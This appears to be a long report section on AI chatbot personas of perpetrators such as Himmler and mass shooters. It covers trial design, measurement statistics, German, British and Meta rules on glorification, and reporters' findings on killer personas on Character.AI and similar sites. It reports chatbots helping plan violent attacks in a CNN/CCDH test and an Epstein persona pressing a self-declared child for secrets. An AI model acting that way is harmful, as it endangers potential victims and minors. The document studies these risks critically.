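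Huijgen, van Boxtel and colleagues (2014), in *Testing elementary and secondary school students’ ability to perform historical perspective taking*, gave a Dutch version of the test to 1,270 pupils aged 10 to 17. Older pupils did better than younger ones, and ten professional historians got close to full marks, which suggests the test measures something real. This time, though, scores were unrelated to history grades.

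The test's reliability is only fair. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how consistently people answer related questions, and for most questionnaires it falls between 0 and 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The Dutch version reached 0.62, or 0.69 without the statements about Hannes's role. That is enough to compare large groups, but not to judge one pupil. Low reliability also makes real differences look smaller, roughly in proportion to the square root of alpha. With an alpha of 0.69, a true difference of 0.40 standard deviations would show up as about 0.33.

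A designer can't simply swap Hannes for a railway clerk, either. When Huijgen and colleagues wrote a version about slavery, its alpha was 0.25, and pupils' scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.23. The topic may not be the only reason for these low figures, because the pupils knew less about slavery and the new version also asked them to judge a historical source. Hartmann, Sauer and Hasselhorn (2009), in *Perspektivenübernahme als Kompetenz für den Geschichtsunterricht*, likewise list dependence on context among the problems of measuring historical skills. Huijgen's team also drafted a scenario about policemen whom the Nazis asked to sign a collaboration document. Teachers thought it required too much knowledge for the youngest pupils, but it might suit a trial with seventeen-year-olds.

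Another possible problem is that students may already be good at historical perspective taking. In *Toward Historical Perspective Taking* (2017), most of 143 students aged 15 and 16 performed well, which would leave a persona little room to improve their scores. The researchers also examined how 36 of the students reasoned. A persona trial should do the same, because a ticked box doesn't show why a student chose that answer.

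A more basic weakness of the Hannes test for this purpose is that an admirer of Hitler could get full marks. The admirer would agree that Hitler looked like a strong leader and reject the statement that nobody could approve of what the Nazis had done. The statements that place Hannes in his time also explain his vote by inexperience, hardship or gullibility, and he doesn't share the Nazis' hatred of Jews in any of them. A persona that excused perpetrators as naive could therefore raise learners' scores.

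The trial should add an open question, such as how Himmler could describe mass murder as decent. Two people who don't know which lesson a student had should grade the answers. A good answer gives Himmler's reasons, ties them to something he said or wrote, and explains what he left out.

Factual questions are easier. Huijgen and colleagues used four multiple-choice questions per topic, including one on the year Hitler came to power. A persona trial also needs questions about the errors the software is likely to teach. For example, students could choose from "Himmler later regretted the killings", "Himmler was never told about them" and "No reliable record shows that he regretted them".

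Talking to a persona may also lead students to think that historians can question the dead. Totter, Wagner and Bertram (2024), in *Standardized assessment of historical thinking competencies in an intervention study*, developed a test of how well students understand where historical knowledge comes from and how historians work, and validated it with 354 students. The test covers Germany after 1990, so a designer would have to adapt it and validate it again.

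Students should take all these tests without access to the persona. Allen and Hicks point out that a good analysis by an AI model is no evidence that the student can analyse anything.

### Measuring warmth, admiration and blame

A feeling thermometer is the simplest measure of warmth. Herzner asked students what feelings they had towards four people, and deliberately put Hitler neither first nor last. A designer should add an "I don't know who this is" option and a separate rating for the software, so that students can record that they enjoyed the chat without rating the person more warmly. Cronbach's alpha can't be used to assess the thermometer's reliability because it is a single question, so the only direct check is to ask the same students again when nothing has happened in between that would change their feelings.

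Wishful identification needs its own questions, such as "I would like to be more like him" and "I wish people obeyed me the way they obeyed him", each rated from 1 to 7. Nearly everyone will probably choose 1, so the average will hardly move. Counting the students who answer above 4 is more useful, as is reading their explanations, since some will have misread the scale or been joking. Cronbach's alpha can also be unstable when almost all the answers are the same.

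Questions about responsibility show whether a student has begun to excuse him. Herzner asked students how far they agreed that the German population was a victim of Nazism. Agreement averaged 3 out of 5 among students who had not yet seen the comedy and 2.36 among those who had. Those who had seen it may have held ordinary Germans more responsible, as Levy hoped. But the groups were small, and someone can be both a victim and responsible.

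It is better to have students rate the blame of Hitler, Himmler, the officials and ordinary Germans separately than to have them divide 100 points among the four. If they divide points, a student who learns what the officials did has to take points away from Hitler, even if she blames him as much as ever. Students can also rate statements about the two main grounds for an excuse, such as "Himmler could have acted differently" and "He deserves less blame because he thought he was right".

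Antisemitism scales list stereotypes and record how many a person accepts. The ADL's surveys, for example, include the claim that Jews have too much power in business. Extremism scales measure people's willingness to support a group that breaks the law or uses violence for their cause. One lesson is unlikely to change these opinions much, so the scales are most useful beforehand, to identify students who may react differently from the rest. Students can easily guess the scales' purpose, and a scale that works with adults may not work with fifteen-year-olds. A list of antisemitic claims can also hurt Jewish students and teach the claims to others. A school should probably use a short version at most, weeks before the lesson and with an explanation afterwards.

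### When students give the answer adults want

Most students know what they are supposed to say about Himmler. If they all hide some warmth toward him, the trial will underestimate the differences between lessons. A worse problem arises if one lesson makes students hide more than another. For example, a narrator who keeps correcting Himmler also shows students which opinions adults approve of. The interrupted persona could then look safer only because students had learned to hide their warmth.

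Anonymous answers help, as does having someone other than the teacher collect them. A less obvious task can also help. Students could write a museum label for a photograph of Himmler, and graders could check the labels for excuses and praise.

Survey researchers also use a *list experiment*. Half the students see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "There are things I admire about Himmler". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal whether they agree with the Himmler statement. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with that statement. The estimate is very imprecise, though. With 58 students in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, it could be off by 36 percentage points.

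### A trial with three lessons

A computer assigns each student at random to one of three lessons of the same length:

- *The source packet* alone.
- *The plain persona*, a language model with a short instruction to speak as Himmler in October 1943.
- *The persona with sources and interruptions*, which uses the same documents as the packet.

Comparing the packet with the sourced persona matters most, because it shows whether the persona was worth building. Comparing the two personas shows whether the sources and the narrator make any difference. Comparing the plain persona with the packet gives some idea of what students risk when they use an ordinary persona platform.

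Students in one class can have different lessons if everyone works silently on a screen, but they will talk afterwards, which could make the groups' later results more alike. Assigning whole classes to one lesson or the other avoids some of this but requires more students, because classmates tend to resemble each other. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs 2.2 times as many students.

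The first survey should come about two weeks before the lesson, so that students don't just repeat their earlier answers. The second should come straight after the lesson, and the third perhaps two months later. Everyone needs a debriefing on the day of the lesson, after the second survey. The third survey will therefore measure the combined effect of the lesson and debriefing, which is also what a school would get in practice.

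The researchers should publish their main outcomes and subgroups before they start, because if they look at twenty subgroups afterwards, they can expect about one "significant" result by chance. Three subgroups seem especially worth specifying in advance. The first is students with far-right sympathies, because Baumert's cinemagoers with such sympathies softened the most. The second is students who know little history, who may find the persona harder to contradict. The third is students from communities that the perpetrator persecuted, for whom distress matters at least as much as warmth.

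Estimates from small subgroups will be rough. With 12 such students in each lesson and a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimated difference in warmth would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The researchers could recruit more of these students, or run another trial if the result is worrying.

### How many students the trial needs

The average rating of Hitler in Baumert's survey was 0.55 points higher after the comedy about him than before it, which gives a rough idea of the change to look for. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives the *effect size*, d. Herzner's account doesn't include the standard deviation, so the calculation below assumes 1.5, which makes d about 0.37.

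The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

In this formula, n is the number of students per lesson. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, at 80%. The trial needs about 117 students per lesson, or 351 in all. To detect a difference half as large, it needs four times as many, about 467 per lesson.

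The assumed standard deviation matters a great deal:

| Standard deviation | Students per lesson to detect 0.55 | To detect half of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 52 | 208 |
| 1.5 (assumed above) | 117 | 467 |
| 2.0 | 208 | 831 |
| 2.6 | 351 | 1,403 |

The last row is close to the worst case, because with that audience's low averages (0.46 and 1.01), the standard deviation could reach 2.6 only if everybody answered either 0 or 10. A pilot with a few dozen students would give a better estimate.

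If a fifth of the students miss the follow-up, the trial has to start with 147 per lesson to end with 117. Taking each student's first rating into account lowers the number needed because it removes some of the variation. If first and later ratings correlate at 0.6, the trial needs only 64% as many students at follow-up, or about 75 per lesson instead of 117.

### The largest tolerable rise in warmth

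A small trial can easily miss a harmful effect. Suppose 30 students use a persona, 30 read the packet, and the persona group ends up 0.4 points warmer towards Himmler. With the same assumed standard deviation, the 95% *confidence interval*, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.4 to 1.2. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, and a company might announce that its persona had no effect on attitudes, even though the data are also compatible with a rise twice as large as the film's.

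The researchers should instead use a *non-inferiority test*, in which they decide in advance on the largest rise they would accept and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. Suppose the limit is 0.5 points. With 300 students per lesson, a rise of 0.25 would have an interval from 0.01 to 0.49, so the persona would pass even though the rise is statistically significant. The 60-student trial, whose result was not significant, would fail.

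If the persona adds no warmth, it has an 80% chance of passing with about 141 students per lesson. If it adds 0.2 points, it needs about 392 per lesson for the same chance. The developer of a Himmler persona that adds a little warmth therefore has to run a larger trial to show that the persona is acceptable, which seems fair.

No research establishes that 0.5 is the right limit. It is a judgement about how much warmth is worth accepting for better understanding, and the developer has an obvious interest in setting it high. Teachers, historians and people from the communities the perpetrator persecuted should help set this limit, and a similar one for any fall in blame, before anyone sees the results. The persona must also improve understanding over the packet by enough to justify the risk.

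The average can stay within its limit even when one student comes to admire the figure, so the researchers should also count the students whose warmth or wishful identification rises above the midpoint. If none of 117 students rises above it, the true share could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 2,500 of 100,000 users.

### Protecting the pupils who take part

Schoolchildren shouldn't be the first to try the persona. Language models can play the students first, which is an easy way to find out whether a simulated Himmler starts apologising when pressed, but they can't show how real students will feel. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* warns that simulated students may be too idealised and too alike. It also cites an earlier review in which almost half the studies had not formally checked their simulated learners against anything.

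Adult university students could try all three lessons next. If the plain persona exceeds the limit on warmth with them, the school trial should compare only the packet and the sourced persona. If the plain persona stays in, pupils who use it should see corrections to its main falsehoods the same day.

An ethics committee should approve the school trial, and parents and pupils should agree to it. They need to know that the character was a mass murderer and that software writes most of his words. Pupils who opt out get the packet instead, and a teacher stays in the room. Someone independent of the developer should check the results after the first few classes and have the power to stop the trial.

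Pupils will be more honest if nobody can identify them, and European data-protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions and religion. But if the answers are anonymous, nobody can help a pupil who writes that he wants to finish what Himmler started. One compromise is to store answers under code numbers and let only the school's child-protection officer match them to names, in cases that everyone has agreed on beforehand. Pupils should know before they begin who might read their answers and what would lead that person to talk to them, even though this may make a few of them less candid.

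## Writing platform rules that separate study from praise

A platform that lets anyone publish a persona can't test each one on a few hundred students, as a school can with a single Himmler persona before relying on it, so it needs written rules that a moderator can apply in a few minutes. Legislators and social media companies already have such rules for symbols, speeches and posts. German criminal law depends largely on the material's purpose, and British law on whether people would take it as a model to copy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires users to make clear that they aren't praising anyone.

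### German law and the purpose of a swastika

Section 86 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) bans spreading propaganda meant to continue the aims of a former Nazi organisation. Section 86a bans the public use of such organisations' symbols, including flags, uniforms, slogans and greetings. Section 130 makes it a crime to approve of, deny or play down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb the public peace. It also bans approving of, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule in a way that disturbs the peace and violates the victims' dignity. A 2022 amendment extended section 130 to other genocides and war crimes when the statement is likely to stir up hatred or violence.

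These bans exempt acts that serve civic education, art, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. A museum can therefore display an SS uniform, even though wearing one to a rally is banned.

Until August 2018, Germany's game ratings body did not use the exception and refused to rate any game that showed swastikas. The German edition of *Wolfenstein II* (2017), a game about shooting Nazis, renamed Hitler, removed his moustache and dropped the references to Jews. The rule against Nazi symbols had helped to remove the Nazis' victims from the story. The ratings body now considers each game separately.

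The exception can also apply only after someone has been investigated. In *Germany's dystopian free speech crisis*, the Free Speech Union, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, describes how Berlin police investigated a 69-year-old scholar of National Socialism for resharing a meme. It compared Hitler's invasion of Czechoslovakia with Putin's invasion of Ukraine, and police investigated because it showed Hitler wearing a swastika armband. The group is hardly a neutral source. Still, a teacher facing a similar investigation might well stop using pictures of Hitler, even if she expected to be cleared.

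### The British test of emulation

Britain's *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging terrorism, directly or indirectly. Glorification includes "any form of praise or celebration", but praising an attack counts as indirect encouragement only if people could infer that they should copy such conduct "in existing circumstances". Courts must consider the whole statement and how the speaker published it. The speaker must also have intended to encourage terrorism or been reckless about doing so.

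The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) gives the example of circulating a picture of Brenton Tarrant, who murdered Muslims in Christchurch, and calling him a hero. Calling a nineteenth-century assassin a hero is probably not an offence, because few people would take it as advice for today.

Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland and a victim of terrorism, tried to remove the emulation requirement for praise of attacks linked to banned organisations. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that such praise normalizes terrorism for young people, and described parents at a St Patrick's Day parade buying their children balaclavas and scarves with IRA slogans. The minister, Lord Hanson, defended the requirement as a "historical safeguard". The Lords adopted her change, but the Commons rejected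 it in April 2026 by 278 votes to 73, according to Parallel Parliament.

Foster has identified a gap, since much admiration remains legal. In July 2026 the security minister said that a preacher who had posted admiringly about the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah did not meet the threshold for an offence, as Prinsley (2026) reports in *‘Support for terrorism going unpunished’ shadow justice secretary warns as radical preacher*. But a platform can reasonably forbid more than the law does, because it can only delete a persona or close an account, whereas a criminal court can send someone to prison for up to 15 years.

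The Act is also hard to apply to personas because it was written for statements that someone publishes to the public, while a persona generates a new reply for one user. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) calls radicalisation by chatbots the most difficult problem that generative AI raises for terrorism law. The *Terms of Reference* for a new review (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026) include how the offence should work online.

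Designers can still borrow an idea from it. A defendant accused only of recklessness can argue that the statement was not his own view and that this was clear in the circumstances. No reported case has tested this defence, but it is sensible to require a persona to make the same thing clear. A narrator who interrupts Himmler does this much better than a disclaimer at the start.

### Meta's definition of glorification

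Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* has more detailed definitions than either law. It defines glorification as defending a listed person's violent or hateful acts as justified, celebrating them as an achievement, or wishing to join the group or be the attacker. An argument that a massacre was necessary therefore qualifies even if it expresses no admiration. Meta's term covers much of what teachers would call normalization.

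Meta lets users report news about these people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. For example, someone may write that Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, shows how complex radicalisation can be. Condemnation includes mockery, and a separate rule allows satire. But Meta removes posts if users don't make their intent clear.

A perpetrator persona would have difficulty complying with these rules. Meta removes "representation", which includes stating that you are a listed person, and a persona does that when it introduces itself. Meta also treats quoting such a person as support unless a caption condemns, reports or neutrally discusses the words. The persona's words would break the rules on their own, so whether they were allowed would depend on the material around them. If the persona has a narrator, each reply at least has something like a caption.

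The remorseful Himmler persona would probably get past all three sets of rules. It doesn't approve of the genocide or encourage anyone to repeat it, and a moderator at Meta could easily mistake its regret for condemnation. The rules deal with praise, so they don't address the persona's misrepresentation of Himmler. A platform that lists personas as educational needs a separate rule about accuracy.

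### A quotation that Goebbels never wrote

In October 2020, a Facebook user shared a quotation wrongly attributed to Goebbels. It advised appealing to emotions and instincts instead of trying to win over intellectuals, and treated truth as less important than tactics and psychology. The post contained no picture, Nazi symbol or comment. The user had also shared it two years earlier, and Facebook's "memory" feature suggested posting it again. Facebook then removed it.

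*Nazi quote* (2021), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined the company's reasons for removing a post that attributed a quotation to Goebbels. Facebook had listed the Nazi party internally as a hate organisation since 2009, and Goebbels as a dangerous individual. Its moderators treated any quotation attributed to such a person as support for him, whether or not it was genuine, unless the user added an explanation. They looked only at the post and not at the comments below it, which suggested that the user's friends had understood that the post compared Donald Trump's presidency with the Nazi regime.

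The Board overturned the removal. It found that the quotation neither promoted Nazi ideology nor endorsed the regime's violence, and that Facebook's public rules had not made clear that users must explain such quotations. It considered the company's aim legitimate, but the rule too unclear and the removal disproportionate. The Board asked Facebook to tell users which rule they had broken, define terms such as "praise" with examples, and publish its list of dangerous people or at least examples from it. Facebook restored the post, according to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote* (2023).

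The Board accepted that a company with so many posts to moderate may sometimes have to remove those with too little context, so its decision did not give users general permission to quote Goebbels.

However, Meta also removed four posts whose users had given the context that Facebook said the first user should have given. Each post quoted the line that a lie told a thousand times becomes the truth, again attributed to Goebbels, and added a caption criticising false information in the present. According to the Oversight Board's *Goebbels Quote* (2023), Meta restored the posts only after the Board raised the appeals. Four appeals can't show how often moderators make this mistake, but they do show that moderators don't always apply an exception, even when it is written into the policy.

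Meta had similar trouble with the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which it always treated as praise when used for a listed person. The word has several meanings, and according to the Oversight Board, Meta acknowledged that it might be removing a lot of speech that praised nobody. The Intercept (2023) also reported that Meta had admitted internally that its wider policy had censored more than it intended. In December 2023, Meta replaced its ban on "praise" with the current ban on "glorification" and "unclear references".

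The first decision did not depend on whether Goebbels really wrote the words, and this hardly mattered for a post about Trump. But in a history lesson, a persona that taught students a fake quotation would have failed at its main job.

### What AI companies forbid

ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reports in *Prohibited Content* that Character.AI's guidelines encouraged bold storytelling but banned any promotion or depiction of real-world violence or extremist ideologies. Taken literally, a ban on depiction would stop a simulated Himmler from mentioning his crimes. The company also banned impersonating public figures without permission or outside "permissible contexts". ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* points out that the company did not define that phrase. The guidelines also prohibited content that demeaned people for their race or religion. Users under 18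 got a separate model with fewer characters. ConductAtlas found the same text in October 2026.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for terrorism or hate-based violence, and for impersonation. They also prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A clearly labelled Himmler persona that produces only text probably doesn't break this rule. A ban on "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" is harder to interpret. It might cover a sixteen-year-old playing Göring, though it was presumably not written with history lessons in mind.

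OpenAI also publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the spec's headings include rules against contributing to violent extremist agendas and against hateful content directed at protected groups. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it aims to allow neutral questions about violence for historical or educational reasons. A student's question to a simulated Himmler may well be neutral, but a faithful answer in his voice won't be, so a developer still has to guess how the rules apply.

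Anthropic's 2024 usage policy, which the company has since revised, barred people from promoting violent extremism or hateful behaviour. It also barred depicting support for people associated with either. An accurate simulation of Himmler would express support for the SS, so a strict reader could have applied the second rule to a simulated interview based on historical sources as well as to propaganda.

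Smaller providers have different rules. JanitorAI's *Harassment* bans discriminatory attacks on real people and groups, even as satire. Glif's *Community Guidelines* prohibit hate groups' symbols and content that glorifies terrorism or violent extremism. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* forbid users to engage with bots in ways that promote hate, so users are responsible as well as the bot's creator. According to ConductAtlas, the video company Runway explicitly bans glorifying genocide. Naming genocide is useful because a rule that mentions only terrorism may miss crimes committed by governments.

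None of these rules separates a persona that cites documents from one that makes everything up. Vague wording can also affect training as well as moderation, because many developers say they train their models to avoid output that would break their policies, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). If a company bans Nazi opinions without allowing sourced quotation, its model may again portray Himmler as apologetic.

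### Banning names, judging purpose or reading the conversation

A platform could ban Hitler, Himmler and other notorious perpetrators by name. The case for keeping Hitler out of commercial chat altogether is stronger than it may sound. A company that sells conversation usually earns more when people keep talking, so it has a financial reason to make its Hitler pleasant to talk to. Users talk to him without a teacher or a museum guard nearby. A source packet can teach most of the same history, and nobody has shown that a persona does it better. Moderators misread even captioned quotations, which are far easier to judge than an open-ended chat. A survivor's family can also understand a ban and rely on it. On this view, it is worth losing a few good lessons to keep companies from selling conversations with Hitler.

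People who oppose bans can point to the Goebbels cases, in which Facebook removed five posts because of his name, though all five criticised something in the present. A ban would also remove the sourced interview and the satire, while an admirer could evade it by renaming his bot "the Austrian painter". It would shut out companies that sell supervised history tools to schools, since they are commercial too.

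Lists of names also tend to reflect fame and the concerns of whoever wrote them. Meta's policy names Nazism and three forms of white supremacism or separatism as hateful ideologies, and defines terrorists as non-state actors. Stalin ran a state, so it isn't clear that the policy covers him. The railway clerk whose excuses might teach students most is unlikely to be on any list.

Most of the case for a ban concerns selling open-ended companionship with a murderer, which a platform can ban directly. The platform can still check personas for certain names before publication, but it should send matches to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

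Rules that judge purpose, as German law does, can distinguish a swastika used to teach in a museum from the same symbol used to recruit at a rally. A court has time to investigate the purpose, but a moderator must rely mostly on the maker's description, and anyone can type "for educational purposes only". Moderators should therefore check the stated purpose. If a persona is described as teaching how Stalin justified the terror, they can ask it about the terror and see whether it does.

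Reviewers who judge content and context will catch admirers who label their work educational, and can protect critics who forgot to. This takes longer than checking labels, and reviewers will disagree. Personas are harder to review because there is no finished text to read. The reviewer needs the persona's instructions, its public page and a fixed set of test questions. Some questions should be ones students would ordinarily ask, and others should invite praise, ask for a joke about the victims or request a new speech. A persona that passes every test question may still fail on another, so approval should lapse when the maker changes the instructions or the company changes the model.

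This seems the best basis for the final decision, with names and purposes helping to decide what needs checking.

### Recent crimes and living families

A platform can't just prohibit personas of anyone whose victims are still alive. Some Holocaust survivors are alive in 2026, so the rule would cover Himmler. It would also cover the organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and students have good reason to study how those organisers thought.

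A fixed period doesn't work well either. Later attackers have studied and copied the 1999 Columbine school shooting for more than two decades, so a twenty-year limit would have allowed personas of its perpetrators while people were still imitating them. The British phrase "in existing circumstances" is more useful because it directs attention to whether people might copy the crime now.

Material about recent attackers is also poorly suited to teaching. The attacker often wrote much of it to become famous, and a trial may still be going on. Meta removes attackers' own content about their attacks, as well as other people's images of the moment of attack when victims are visible. A persona built from a shooter's manifesto would republish the manifesto in interactive form.

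Personas of killers can also hurt victims' families. A mother can avoid a book about the man who killed her daughter more easily than she can avoid screenshots of his persona that strangers share, and the persona may invent new remarks about her child. Platforms should refuse speaking personas of attackers whom people still imitate, or whose crimes are so recent that bereaved families are still dealing with investigations and trials. Lessons can still cover the same events in the third person.

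For older atrocities with living survivors, the maker should consult survivors' organisations before publication and be willing to change or drop the persona. Survivors won't all agree, and no single organisation speaks for all of them. Relatives of a named victim also need a quick way to have that victim removed from the persona's replies. The perpetrator's family should be able to object to made-up claims about living relatives, but not to an accurate account of his crimes.

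### A decision table

The reviewer can observe each feature below in the persona's page, its instructions or the test conversations.

| Feature | Suggests study | Suggests praise |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A question the user should be able to answer afterwards | Friendship, romance, inspiration or no purpose at all |
| User's role | Interviewer, critic or adviser to the target | Follower, partner or accomplice |
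| Sourcing | Dated documents linked to each reply | None, or only the perpetrator's propaganda |
| Presence of victims | Their own words, and the results of orders | Missing, or there to be hurt or mocked |
| Reward for cruelty | None | Points, affection or progress for approving of harm |
| Imagery | A small documentary photograph with a caption | Heroic portraits, regalia or attack footage |
| Audience age | Adults, or older students with a teacher | Children, or nobody knows |

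Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because a maker could offset a reward for cruelty with a tasteful photograph. These rules work better:

- *Remove* the persona if it rewards cruelty, invites users to admire or copy the crimes, or plays a recent or still-imitated attacker. No label or footnote makes up for any of these.
- *Send it back* if it claims to teach history but has no sources or no victims, or if the user speaks as the perpetrator without strict limits.
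- *Allow* it if it passes both checks, and set an age limit. Satire can skip the sourcing requirement, but it must not present itself as history.

When a platform rejects a persona, it should tell the maker which feature broke the rules and allow an appeal, as the Oversight Board recommended for posts.

A yes-or-no age check isn't enough. The interactive story service AI Dungeon sorts stories by theme as well as violence, and its level for pre-teens has clear right and wrong and characters without complex psychology. A perpetrator persona worth using in class can't fit that level, because its complicated motives are the reason to talk to it.

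### Five personas

Here is how five imaginary submissions look to a reviewer:

| | Stalin interview | Hitler companion | Wannsee role-play | Satirical dictator | Recent shooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain the terror | "Someone who gets you" | Explain the conference | Comedy | "Research" |
| User's role | Interviewer | Friend | Nazi official | Heckler | Interviewer |
| Sources | Linked | None | Minutes, then improvisation | Not required | Manifesto |
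| Victims | Letters and case files | None | Numbers only | Never the joke | Named, without consent |
| Reward | None | Affection | Points for efficiency | None | New "confessions" |
| Imagery | Small photograph | Uniformed portrait | Photograph of the villa | Cartoon | Attack footage |
| Age | 16 and over, with teacher | Unchecked | 17, with teacher | Adults | Unchecked |
| Decision | Allow | Remove | Send back | Allow | Remove |

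The Stalin interview is the easiest to approve, though its sources still need careful checking. Stalin gave polished interviews to foreign visitors, including H. G. Wells, who came away in 1934 thinking he had never met a more candid, fair and honest man. A persona based only on those interviews could link every reply to a source and still fool students as Stalin fooled Wells. The persona must also address the execution lists Stalin signed. The reviewer should ask about one of them and check that the narrator shows who was on it.

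The Hitler companion would be unacceptable even if it never said anything antisemitic. It might remember the user's birthday, complain about the user's boss and grow warmer whenever the user agrees with it. The maker could remove the portrait and add an educational label, but the user would still be using it for Hitler's friendship. In Germany, showing him in Nazi uniform could also break section 86a of the Criminal Code, and the exception for teaching probably wouldn't apply.

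The Wannsee role-play is the hardest case. Its maker may be a conscientious teacher who wants students to see how educated officials discussed murder as administration. But the surviving minutes are a summary full of euphemisms, not a transcript. Adolf Eichmann, who drafted them, testified at his trial that the participants had talked openly about killing. A student playing a participant therefore has to invent the arguments, and she earns points for solving the Nazis' problems faster. A revised version could drop both the role-playing and the points. The software could present only what the minutes contain, while the student marks each euphemism, finds out what it meant and follows one deportation to its end.

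The satirical dictator might be a vain Mussolini who loses every argument with his barber. Meta allows satire that attributes the offensive elements to someone in order to mock him. A reviewer can therefore provoke the persona for ten minutes and check whether the joke is still on Mussolini. If a user can get him to joke about the Ethiopians his army gassed, the persona fails. A persona that passes could still do some harm, since Levy's comedy seems to have made audiences slightly warmer towards Hitler. But a platform that banned everything with a similarly small risk would have to ban a lot of good comedy.

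The persona of a recent mass shooter has an interviewer, a research label and a genuine source in the shooter's manifesto, so a careless reviewer might approve it. But quoting the manifesto at length gives the shooter the audience he wanted, and any new "confession" from the persona is invented. Researchers who need the manifesto can read it in an archive with controlled access. The platform should remove the persona without waiting for a complaint, because the first one may come from a victim's family.

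## Finding and handling user-made personas that celebrate perpetrators

The shooter persona in the last example was imaginary, but reporters and researchers have found many real ones since 2024. They needed no special skill to do this, as they mostly typed killers' names or related keywords into a platform's search box and read what came up.

### What investigators found

In October 2024, Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators* reported at least 16 Character.AI personas of Adam Lanza, who murdered twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. It also reported 20 of Salvador Ramos, who murdered nineteen children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022. Several put the user inside the school on the day of the attack. After the reporter asked about them, the company removed the Sandy Hook simulations, a persona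 of Hitler's companion Eva Braun and several others. A spokesperson said the company moderated characters "both proactively and in response to user reports".

The reporter found no persona of Elliot Rodger, who killed six people near a California university in 2014, and the company's filter blocked almost everything the one Hitler persona wrote, so the company could apparently keep particular people off the site. But when Futurism searched in December 2024, it found Rodger, along with dozens of personas of other killers and some of murdered children. A few had hundreds of thousands of views. Futurism says it emailed examples to the company, which deleted them but never answered its questions.

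Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, reported the widest search in *Character Flaws* (2025). Its researchers used a sample of keywords about violent extremism to search Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for personas that were active on 31 January 2025. All five platforms had some, but none had more than 50. The results included six personas of Hitler and nearly a dozen of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive. About a dozen more portrayed Black or Jewish people as degrading stereotypes, apparently for users to abuse. The researchers also found over 10,000 personas of sexualized minors.

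Fifty is very few for sites with tens or hundreds of thousands of personas, as Graphika points out. It is an even smaller share of Character.AI, where *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) collected over three million between July 2024 and January 2025. But keyword searches only give a minimum, because some makers disguise who a persona is or what it is for. A few months earlier, Gazetteer SF had found 36 personas of just two men. The company had deleted some of those by January, so the two counts are compatible, but neither is complete.

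In March 2026 Futurism ran another quick keyword search on Character.AI and again found personas of Lanza, Rodger and both Columbine killers, plus seven other attackers. One account offered 24 personas of mass killers, all with real names and photographs. The maker of one persona had described a school shooter as "caring, sweet and violent". The company did not immediately reply.

Deleting personas after a reporter complains doesn't seem to keep similar ones away for long. Character.AI removed personas of Jeffrey Epstein in October 2024, after an inquiry from Gazetteer SF. In January 2025 Graphika found one on the platforms it searched, with a scenario inviting the user to Epstein's island. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found "Bestie Epstein" on Character.AI, which pressed its reporter for her secrets after she had said she was a child (*A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot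 flirting with children*, Uncovered). The persona had logged more than 3,000 conversations (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company removed it and said it invested "tremendous resources" in safety. By March 2026 the site had an "Epstein Island Adventure" (*Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios*, Gadget Review).

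That month, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a different kind of test, in which they asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Character.AI's bots did worst, helping with targets and weapons 83.3% of the time, according to Futurism. The test doesn't measure glorification, though. A persona could refuse every question about weapons and still present a school shooter as the perfect boyfriend, and a bot could suggest a target without ever mentioning an earlier killer.

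### What these personas do to users

None of these counts shows that anyone came to admire a killer. The median persona in Lee and Joseph's collection had 373 interactions and one like, so a persona with several thousand interactions is more popular than most. But a few devoted users could account for much of that total, and others may have chatted out of curiosity, to insult the killer, or to write an article about him.

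Graphika noticed that Hitler personas imitated his way of talking and his ideology, whereas most personas of mass shooters seemed to exist for erotic role-play, with the murders as backstory. A filter that looks for extremist opinions would therefore miss many of the shooter personas. A user who flirts with a simulated killer wants his company, which is different from wishful identification, which is wanting to be him. Lee and Joseph found that personas' opening messages often portrayed the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters. This was true of the site generally, but it suggests that a survey of people who use perpetrator personas should ask about attraction and imitation separately.

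Some makers belong to the True Crime Community, an online fandom of serial killers and mass murderers that is older than these chatbots. Its members have different motives. In 2018 the Finnish researchers Jenni Raitanen and Atte Oksanen described an online subculture around school shootings that included people who collected facts, people who were attracted to the killers, and potential copycats.

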